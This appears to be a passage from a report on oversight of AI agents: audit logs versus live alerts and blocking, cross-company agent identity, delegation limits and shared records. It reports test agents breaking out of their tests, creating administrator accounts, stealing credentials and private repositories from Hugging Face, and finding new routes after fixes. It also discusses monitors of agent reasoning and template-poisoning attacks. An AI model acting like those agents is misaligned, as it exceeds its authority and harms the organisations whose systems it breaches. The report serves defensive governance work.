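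A week is the best of these choices, and a month is slightly worse than no wait. If the company reviewed its log only once a quarter, which is as slow as the Medicare case, a week's wait would catch very little. With faster detection, the company could use a shorter wait.

Another option is rollback, which restores the state before the action. This works well for a database if the record includes the old value. Rollback gets harder once other people have relied on the mistake. If staff have already ordered racks and cables for the unwanted servers, the company will still have those after it cancels the servers. The links between records can help find these later actions.

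Rollback also can't restore secrecy. After the July incident, OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but that wouldn't delete the copies of four private code repositories that the agents had already downloaded from it.

A company could therefore sort its agent's actions by what it would take to reverse them. It can let the agent edit internal records freely and rely on rollback, and it can hold payments for a few days. Neither remedy works for sending confidential files to outsiders, so that action needs a check beforehand.

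### Live alerts

Supporters of records can also reply that nobody has to wait weeks to read them. OpenAI now has models read its agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and METR did not check the claim. The claim also does not cover whether staff would have acted on the alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood where the activity came from and let the test continue.

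Agents can also do a lot in an hour. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of multi-agent systems can become overloaded before people can intervene.

OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. This would make the two sides' designs more alike, since an alert that pauses an agent is a form of enforcement. Unlike a simple policy check, which evaluates one action, the alert can respond to a pattern of actions. But it still comes too late if the first action in the pattern did the damage.

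### Turning records into better rules

A record of one failure can help prevent the next, which is probably the strongest reason for people who favor enforcement to want good records too. For example, a company that found the stale limit in its purchase log could add the freshness clause described earlier.

However, the rule has to be broad enough. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the route that its records had revealed, but the agents found another within about a day of testing resuming. After its own incident, AISI adopted a broader rule. Its staff will now have to justify internet access for each test, whereas access used to be the default in this kind of test. This rule covers many routes that no agent has tried yet.

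Learning from records also does not protect the people harmed by the first failure. That may be acceptable when the failure is a duplicate order for printer paper, but it is harder to defend when the failure exposes medical files.

### Comparing prevention with faster detection

The incidents can't show how much harm each approach avoids, because nobody ran the same work with the other approach. OpenAI's follow-up experiments come closest. In preliminary tests, giving its models the instructions and surrounding program used in its products cut their tendency to compromise systems outside the test by more than 99%. In a separate experiment, a reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs it examined. These results measure how often agents misbehave and how often a reviewer notices, so they don't show which approach would have prevented more harm to Hugging Face.

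Replaying old runs also can't show what the agent would have done after being stopped, only that a reviewer would have flagged the action. This matters because the agents in July kept looking for new routes.

A better test would assign the same workflows at random to four set-ups: ordinary records with a weekly review, live alerts, blocking, and live alerts with blocking. Testers would plant the same errors in each and keep identical records throughout. Let $L_0$ be the total loss with ordinary records, $L_D$ the loss with live alerts, $L_P$ with blocking, and $L_{PD}$ with both. Then

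$$\text{harm avoided by prevention} = L_0 - L_P, \qquad \text{harm avoided by faster detection} = L_0 - L_D$$

The difference $L_P - L_{PD}$ is the further reduction in loss from adding alerts once blocking is in place. Suppose testers plant 20 bad orders that would each lose $1,000. Blocking alone stops 16, leaving a loss of $4,000. Alerts alone let staff reverse 14, leaving a loss of $6,000. If alerts are equally effective on the four orders that blocking missed, staff would reverse 70% of them on average, and the expected loss would fall to $1,200. If alerts catch only orders that blocking would have stopped anyway, the loss stays at $4,000 and the company still pays for the alert software and staff time.

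Testers should count all losses until someone contains the problem, minus whatever the company recovers. Counting losses only up to the alert would have made 27 June look like a success. Testers should also report the useful work that each set-up blocks or delays, and give separate results for actions the company can reverse and those it can't. Prevention will probably do better on irreversible actions, but how much better it does on ordinary purchases is an open question.

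Testers need to plant errors because serious failures are rare. If one happens in every 10,000 runs, 30,000 runs of each set-up would produce only about three, too few for a reliable comparison. But some failures are ones nobody would think to plant, such as agents building their own message board. To learn how each approach handles those, testers would also need to follow real deployments over a long period and publish the dates each failure began, was discovered and ended.

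## Whether checks can work across organisations

A company can run an experiment like that on its own agents, but not on a supplier's. It can't read the supplier's log, change the supplier's rules or pause the supplier's agent. When a purchase involves other companies, each check depends on evidence that another company controls.

People disagree about how companies could trust such evidence. Some expect open protocols to let agents from companies that don't know each other verify one another, much as a browser checks the certificate of a shop its user has never visited. Reece (2026) takes this view in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an Internet-Draft addressed to WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for software that runs across several systems. Reece wants a company to be able to verify authority that another company issued, without needing a separate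 agreement for each deal.

Others think a common authority or contract has to come first, because a valid signature doesn't oblige anyone to pay a refund. The server marketplace described earlier works this way. Reid and colleagues also find that the less governance two agents share, the fewer controls a company can apply itself.

Adding a broker to the server purchase shows where the difficulties are. The procurement agent, which still has its $20,000 limit, passes part of the job to an outside broker's agent, which orders from the supplier's selling agent. The buyer and the supplier have never dealt with each other.

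| Component | Inside one company | In the brokered purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company's directory lists the agent and its owner | The supplier has no entry for the buyer or its agent |
| Authority | The ordering system can read the current limit | The supplier sees only what the broker's agent presents |
| Intent | One policy defines "total price" | The buyer and the supplier may define it differently |
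| Records | One log can cover the whole job | Each company holds a part and may refuse to share it |

### Knowing who sent the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe three tools that would help the supplier: identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding connects an agent, or some of its actions, to a legally recognised person or company. When an agent places an order, for example, someone authenticates the buyer and links the buyer's identity to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private and release it only for a legal claim, much as a vehicle registry holds the owner's details behind a public number plate. The supplier would then know that it could find someone to answer for an unpaid order.

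Certification provides assurance about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without a person's approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. A certificate is useful only if the supplier can check that it belongs to this agent and that nobody has withdrawn it. The issuer also has to check what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. They cite evidence that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

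An agent ID, a version of the identifier described earlier, covers one instance of an agent, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user, with its own tools, memory and history. It can carry the agent's certificates and link the agent to any sub-agents it creates. Existing identifiers do only some of this. For example, an access token can identify a customer to one service, but it doesn't link the same agent's activity across several. However, agent IDs help only where other companies recognise them, and an attacker can steal one or use it to choose a target.

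All three tools depend on someone having checked who the buyer is. Software can get a company's verification key automatically, but Reece treats confirming that the key belongs to the real company as a separate step. An impostor could register a web address that resembles the buyer's, publish a key there and sign every message correctly. Public infrastructure can reduce this risk, but Reece accepts that "no mechanism removes it".

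Reece proposes doing the difficult check once. The supplier confirms the buyer's identity at first contact, perhaps through a company register and a phone call, and stores the buyer's key. When the buyer later changes keys, it signs the new key with the old one, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat the check. Open protocols can therefore make the hundredth purchase between two companies as easy to verify as the second. Before the first purchase, the supplier still needs to rely on someone, and a marketplace that has already checked both companies is an obvious choice.

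### What NIST is asking for

NIST is also working on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes an early draft from February 2026, in which NIST asked whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how companies should issue and withdraw its credentials. The draft drew more than 600 responses.

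NIST used them to write ten principles, which it published on 27 October 2026 in a post by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together call for:

- an identity for each agent that is separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it
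- access that is minimal, temporary and revocable
- human involvement when the stakes rise
- a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try
- a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples.

A buyer could follow much of this advice on its own systems. But an entry tracing the procurement agent to the manager helps the supplier only if the supplier can check it, and the broker's agent needs an equally reliable entry.

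### Amazon and Meta's shopping agent

In 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. Amazon says that Meta never asked for access, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, which the model never reads. Both claims about the login details could be true, since Meta's systems can store a password without giving the model access to it.

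Amazon's terms require an agent to include a short text label in its web requests, and Muse, Meta's agent, doesn't send one. The opinion piece argues that such a label doesn't prove who sent a request, because any program can send the same text. A cryptographic signature would be better evidence, and ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests. But a signature from Meta would show only that the request came from Muse, so Amazon would still need evidence that the customer had authorised the purchase.

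Checks across organisations are harder when an agent uses a customer's own login, because the shop's records show only the customer. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST lists credential sharing among the poor practices that early agent products risk reviving. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* adds that distinguishing people from agents in consumer services remains an open problem.

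Three of Chan and colleagues' tools could help Amazon check Muse: an agent ID would let Amazon recognise it, identity binding would connect it to a customer and to Meta, and a certificate could support Meta's claim about password storage. None of them would oblige Amazon to let Muse in. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent threatens some business models when it compares prices and buys without its user seeing an advertisement. A shop may want agents to identify themselves so that it can turn them away, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents. The two sides could settle that dispute with a contract about access, but not with better identification.

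### Authority after several delegations

After confirming who the buyer and the broker are, the supplier still needs to know what the buyer allowed the broker's agent to do.

A program usually shows its authority with a token, a small piece of data that states what its holder may do. Most tokens suit a single trust domain, a group of systems that are run by the same administration and accept tokens from the same issuer. The buyer's ordering system can check a token with the system that issued it, but the supplier may have no connection to that system.

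Delegation adds another problem. Let $A_k$ be the set of actions that an agent may take after $k$ delegations. Each delegation should keep the authority the same or narrow it:

$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq \cdots \supseteq A_n$$

Suppose a manager authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000 on hardware, and the procurement agent authorises a broker's agent to spend $15,000 of that on servers. The broker's agent then presents the supplier with a token for $18,000. The signature is genuine and the amount is below the manager's limit, but it exceeds the broker's authority by $3,000. The supplier can detect this only by comparing the token with the $15,000 grant. Reece observes that existing systems often leave this comparison to whoever issued the token, so an outsider can't make it.

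The broker's agent could instead present the whole chain of signed grants. Each grant would state the limit and name the next agent's key. The supplier would check every signature and confirm that no grant raises the limit set by the one before it. The broker's agent would also have to prove that it holds the key named in its grant, so that a thief couldn't use a copied chain. Reece's draft requires these properties but deliberately leaves the design open. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism provides them all across companies.

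The broker probably has other clients. Its agent may have general permission to order on account, and a mistake or a malicious message could lead it to charge a different client. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reece would therefore require two conditions for any action $a$ taken for principal $p$:

$$\text{permit}(a) \iff a \in A_n \;\wedge\; a \in E_p$$

Here $E_p$ is the set of actions the principal is entitled to take. The supplier would accept an order on the buyer's account only if the agent had authority to place it and the buyer had that account. Giving the agent all the buyer's permissions would be simpler, but anyone who hijacked the agent would get them too.

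The chain also has to be the agent's only means of access. If the broker's agent has the manager's password, it can log in as the manager without presenting its grant. Reece leaves this problem out of the draft because no check on a grant can catch an agent that doesn't use it. Both the buyer and the broker have to keep such passwords away from their agents.

### When a cut limit doesn't reach the supplier

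At noon on Tuesday the manager cuts the limit to $10,000. The buyer's access system gets the new figure immediately, but the broker's agent still holds a validly signed grant for $15,000.

The supplier could ask the buyer's system about each order. Reece would prefer to avoid these live calls, which slow every action, fail when the other company's server is down, and tell that company when and where its agents are using their authority. The supplier can instead keep a signed list of withdrawn grants and refuse to rely on a list that is too old. If the buyer takes time $d$ to publish a withdrawal, and the supplier accepts lists up to age $\Delta$, then an order under the old grant can succeed for at most

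$$d + \Delta$$

after the change. With five minutes to publish and a maximum age of one hour, the supplier might accept a $15,000 order until 13:05. Shortening the maximum age reduces the risk, but the supplier must then fetch the list more often and refuse more orders when it can't.

A live call seems better for this purchase. The negotiation took days, so another second hardly matters, and the buyer is entitled to know about its own order. Reece's case against live calls is much stronger for an agent that makes thousands of small requests. A supplier could use a cached list for cheap orders and make live calls for expensive ones.

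A supplier also has a reason not to ask whether a buyer's limit still applies, because it might lose the sale. The buyer can address this with a contract that says an order isn't binding if it relies on a limit the buyer had already withdrawn, as long as the withdrawal was published. Without such a rule, the buyer might still have to argue about the bill, even with an excellent record of the withdrawal.

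For large orders, Reece's draft would also let the manager require a person's approval at the time of purchase. The requirement would be part of the grant, and the broker could add conditions but not remove any. Each approval would cover one exact order and could be used only once. If the supplier's software didn't recognise the requirement, it would have to refuse the order. With the $8,000 approval threshold from the earlier mandate example, the $15,000 order would have come back to the manager for approval even if the supplier's list was out of date.

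### When two firms mean different things

Now suppose everyone has the correct limit of $10,000, and the supplier offers four servers for a "total" of $9,600. The supplier's prices exclude tax. At a tax rate of 10%, the buyer will be billed $10,560.

Each company's policy check could pass this order. The supplier's software compares $9,600 with the limit in the grant, and the buyer's software compares the limit with the total in the offer. The signatures prove that both sides agreed to a number, but not that they agreed on what it included. Other ordinary terms can cause the same problem.

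| Term | Buyer's reading | Supplier's reading | Detail to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everything the buyer will pay | The price before tax | Tax, shipping and currency |
| Delivered by Friday | In the buyer's server room | Handed to the courier | The place and the event that count |
| Two-year warranty | Staff repair the server on site | The buyer posts back faulty parts | Who travels, and how soon |

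The agents could settle these points before the order becomes binding. The supplier's agent would fill in a form with each detail and calculate the final bill. The buyer's policy check would compare $10,560 with the limit and block the order. If the figures were acceptable, both companies would sign the same completed form, so a later investigator wouldn't have to guess what "total" meant.

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a payment system that includes a step like this. One signed mandate records what the user asked for, another lists the items and prices, and a third fixes the payment terms. The user approves the list before any money moves. However, the list helps with tax only if it has a field for tax.

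Reece's draft deals with a related technical problem, in which the approval and the order use different formats. The companies would have to declare in advance how the fields correspond, and a missing or ambiguous match would fail the check. That is a sensible default for a $10,000 order, but two strangers can't trade until they share a vocabulary. An industry body or a marketplace has to write that vocabulary, so even the open-protocol approach needs some agreement before the deal.

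### Joining three companies' records

Suppose the order goes through anyway and the buyer disputes it. The buyer's log contains the manager's request and the grant to the broker. The broker's log contains the negotiation, and the supplier's log contains the order it received. Reece notes that no single company sees the whole delegation chain. If the broker's log is missing, an investigator can't connect the supplier's order to the manager's request.

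Each company can sign its own segment and include a link to the segment before it. Hash chains can then expose later changes, as they do inside one company. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, work out such a design in some detail. It extends A2A, an open protocol for messages between agents. Every agent gets an identifier derived from its public key, its provider's web domain and the time:

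$$\text{agent\_id} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{public key} \parallel \text{domain} \parallel \text{time})$$

The agent signs each event, and a log stores the event in a Merkle tree. A separate "proof server" checks that the event is in the log and signs a short statement to that effect. An investigator who wants to verify the server order would:

1. check the signature on the order against the key in the agent's published card
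2. check the proof server's statement that the log contains the order
3. follow the order's pointer to the event before it
4. repeat these checks back to the manager's approval.

A missing proof or mismatched signature breaks the chain at a definite place. The paper's worked example is a US government security review of a cloud service, which has 11 events, five carried out by agents and six by people. A government official approves the scope, agents collect evidence and run scans, staff approve the results, an outside assessor signs a report, and an official makes the final decision.

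The example crosses company boundaries, but it takes place within a review process whose roles and rules already exist. Malkapuram and colleagues leave proofs across several independently run domains to future work, and they report no experiments. The identifier also doesn't solve the first-contact problem, since an impostor with a convincing domain name can generate one too.

### Proving a fact without showing the record

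The companies may not want to exchange their logs. The buyer's log shows the highest price the buyer would have paid, and the broker's shows what other clients are buying. A supplier that saw either would have an advantage in the next negotiation.

With a Merkle tree, a company can reveal one entry and withhold the others. But even one entry may reveal too much, so Malkapuram and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a value is true without revealing the value.

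For example, the buyer could prove that its limit covered the price without disclosing the limit. It first records a commitment $c = H(\ell, s)$, where $\ell$ is the limit, $s$ is a secret random number and $H$ is a hash function. For an order of price $p$, it then proves that

$$\exists\, \ell, s:\quad c = H(\ell, s) \;\wedge\; \ell \ge p$$

In words, the buyer knows a limit and a secret number that produce the recorded commitment, and the limit is at least the price. The supplier learns that a $9,600 order is within the limit, but not whether the limit is $10,000 or $50,000.

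The companies must decide in advance which values to commit to. If nobody committed to the tax treatment, no proof can settle it later. A proof about a false entry is also worthless. An auditor that both companies trust could instead read the full records in confidence and report only the answer. This is less elegant, but it can handle questions that nobody foresaw.

Linked records also carry the privacy risk described earlier. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline or hotel needs all that information, but linked records could bring it together. She adds that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. In the server purchase, for example, the supplier needs to know that the buyer will pay but doesn't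 need the manager's name.

### What researchers have measured

Only one of the recent designs in this area comes with test results, and it addresses a somewhat different problem. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) studies collections of reusable workflows. Many agents upload records of how they completed tasks, and a central service turns these into templates that other agents can follow. Someone who breaks into the service can alter a template and mislead every agent that uses it.

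In one defence, each agent signs its record before uploading it. An agent that later downloads a template also gets several of the signed records behind it. The agent checks the signatures, and a language model then compares the template's steps with what the earlier agents did. To save time, the agent fetches only the records relevant to the path it is taking. It accepts a step if the order and results of the operations fit the records and a large enough share of the records support the step.

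Li and colleagues tested this on questions in mathematics, programming and fact-checking. In the worst case, an attack that reordered the steps cut an agent's accuracy from 83.53% to 10.37%. On a mixture of all the tasks, the defence detected 80.51% of the altered templates and accepted 85.41% of the sound ones. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 78.50% for what appears to be the same set-up. A model judge without the signed records detected 49.20%. Using more records helped, up to about ten.

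The defence missed about one altered template in five. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in practice. If 1% of templates were altered, the defence would flag about 152 of every 1,000 templates, and 95% of those flags would be mistaken. The agents ran on fairly small models, and stronger ones might give better results.

The method assumes that most of the agents contributing records are honest, which is reasonable for a large collection. It can't settle a dispute between a buyer and a supplier whose accounts differ, because two parties can't form a majority. Signatures would still help, since neither side could deny what it had sent.

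Goenka and colleagues object that in existing systems, money often moves before anyone has checked the work. Their system, TessPay, would hold the buyer's money in escrow until the work passes its checks, like the payment scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. The agent doing the work would collect evidence, such as a cryptographic record of its exchange with a website and an attestation of the software it ran. If the evidence fails the checks or arrives too late, the buyer would get a refund.

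The amount of checking depends on the price. Payments under $10 get a light check, and those from $10 to $1,000 need the full set of evidence. For payments above $1,000, such as the server purchase, TessPay would require several independent witnesses or extra hardware evidence, and could add a period for challenges.

Escrow would protect the buyer from paying for an order that was never placed, and it would assure the supplier that the money exists. But a record of a web page that shows "order confirmed" doesn't prove that working servers arrived. Goenka and colleagues don't cover how to check whether the result meets the user's intent, which they leave to future work. They also overstate what hardware isolation can do against malicious instructions. It can protect the agent's program from tampering, but hidden text in a supplier's PDF would still reach the model as ordinary input.

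The security analysis consists of four scenarios worked out on paper. In one, an attacker takes over the part of the system that checks evidence, and the analysis treats the funds as safe because the keys are elsewhere. But the same part also decides when to release the money, so the attacker might not need the keys.

| Design | Measured | Proposed but not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' signed trajectories | About 80% of altered templates detected, and about 15% of sound ones rejected | Use in deals between companies |
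| Malkapuram and colleagues' context lineage | Nothing | Linked events, the proof server and private proofs |
| Goenka and colleagues' TessPay | Nothing | Escrow, evidence of execution and price tiers |

### Who pays, and who keeps the log

A design that works must also be worth the cost to each company. In the server purchase, the supplier would pay to keep records that mainly help the buyer make a claim against it. A marketplace could build the system once and recover the cost through fees. Two companies that trade every week might share the cost. The expense is harder to justify for a one-off order between strangers, although open protocols seem most useful for such orders.

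Whoever runs a shared log can delay entries or refuse to provide proofs, so neither the buyer nor the supplier will want the other to run it. A marketplace is more neutral, but if it earns a commission on each sale, it has some reason to prefer that sales aren't reversed. A specialist company could run the log for a fee, or each company could keep its own log and send the latest hash to the others. This last option is cheap, but it doesn't force any company to produce its records.

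A company may well prefer not to produce them. Suppose the supplier's log shows that its agent lied about stock, and this would cost the supplier a claim of $L$. Without the log, the buyer wins with probability $q$. If the supplier pays a fixed penalty $F$ for a missing record, withholding the log saves it money unless

$$qL + F \ge L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F \ge (1-q)L$$

For a $5,000 claim that the buyer would win 40% of the time without the log, the penalty must be at least $3,000. The contract could instead treat a missing record as proof of the other side's claim, which sets $q$ to 1. Either rule needs someone with the power to enforce it. Reece's draft makes eight of its ten requirements mandatory, but only recommends that companies keep records that others can combine with their own.

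The companies can reduce the problem by exchanging signed receipts during the deal. If the supplier's agent signs each message, the buyer already has a signed record of the promise about stock and doesn't need the supplier's copy. Receipts don't show what happened inside the supplier, such as whether a person told the agent to lie, so a serious dispute may still require a court or an auditor with a right of access.

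### The IETF's uncertain start

A standard format for the records would make all this easier for companies. In May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz, who had already written the draft architecture described earlier, joined Pam Dingle of Microsoft in asking the IETF for a session on creating one (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). They requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, where participants discuss whether a subject needs its own working group, and expected about 100 people.

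The proposed group would define a common data model for audit records and a way to pass the linking information from one company to another, building on existing work where possible. The request lists six working groups with overlapping technology, including WIMSE and OAuth, which deals with delegated access.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Its history page, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), gives no reason. The overlap with other groups may have played a part, but that is a guess. An AUDIT session still took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. The IETF does not appear to have announced a working group by early December.

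Until a standard exists, companies can agree on a format in their contracts or adopt the one their marketplace uses. That works for regular partners, but a supplier with 50 customers might have to support several formats.

### What a pilot would have to show

A pilot could test the central disagreement by having two groups of companies with no previous relationship make the same purchases. One group would rely on open protocols alone. The other would use the same software under a shared contract with rules for limits, records and refunds. Separate companies would have to run the buyer's, broker's and supplier's agents, because a single team would probably give all three the same assumptions.

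Testers would plant faults that cross company boundaries:

| Planted fault | What the pilot should measure |
|---|---|
| An impostor uses a web domain similar to the buyer's | Whether the supplier accepts the order |
| The broker's agent presents more authority than it received | Whether the supplier detects the increase |
| The manager cuts the limit during the negotiation | How long the supplier keeps accepting orders above it |
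| The two companies calculate "total" differently | Whether they notice before the order is binding |
| One company deletes or withholds a record | Whether an outsider can still establish what happened |

The pilot would also need purchases without faults, to show how many good orders the checks block and how much time and money the checks add. An investigator from outside all three companies should reconstruct each disputed order using only the records the companies agree to disclose. The testers could then compare the investigator's account with what they know happened, and list the confidential information the companies had to reveal.

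If companies without a contract detected impostors and excess authority as well as companies with one, that would support the case for open protocols. Companies with a contract might still do better at recovering money and obtaining records. To test this, the pilot would have to let companies lose real money in disputes, because they have little reason to hide records in a demonstration.
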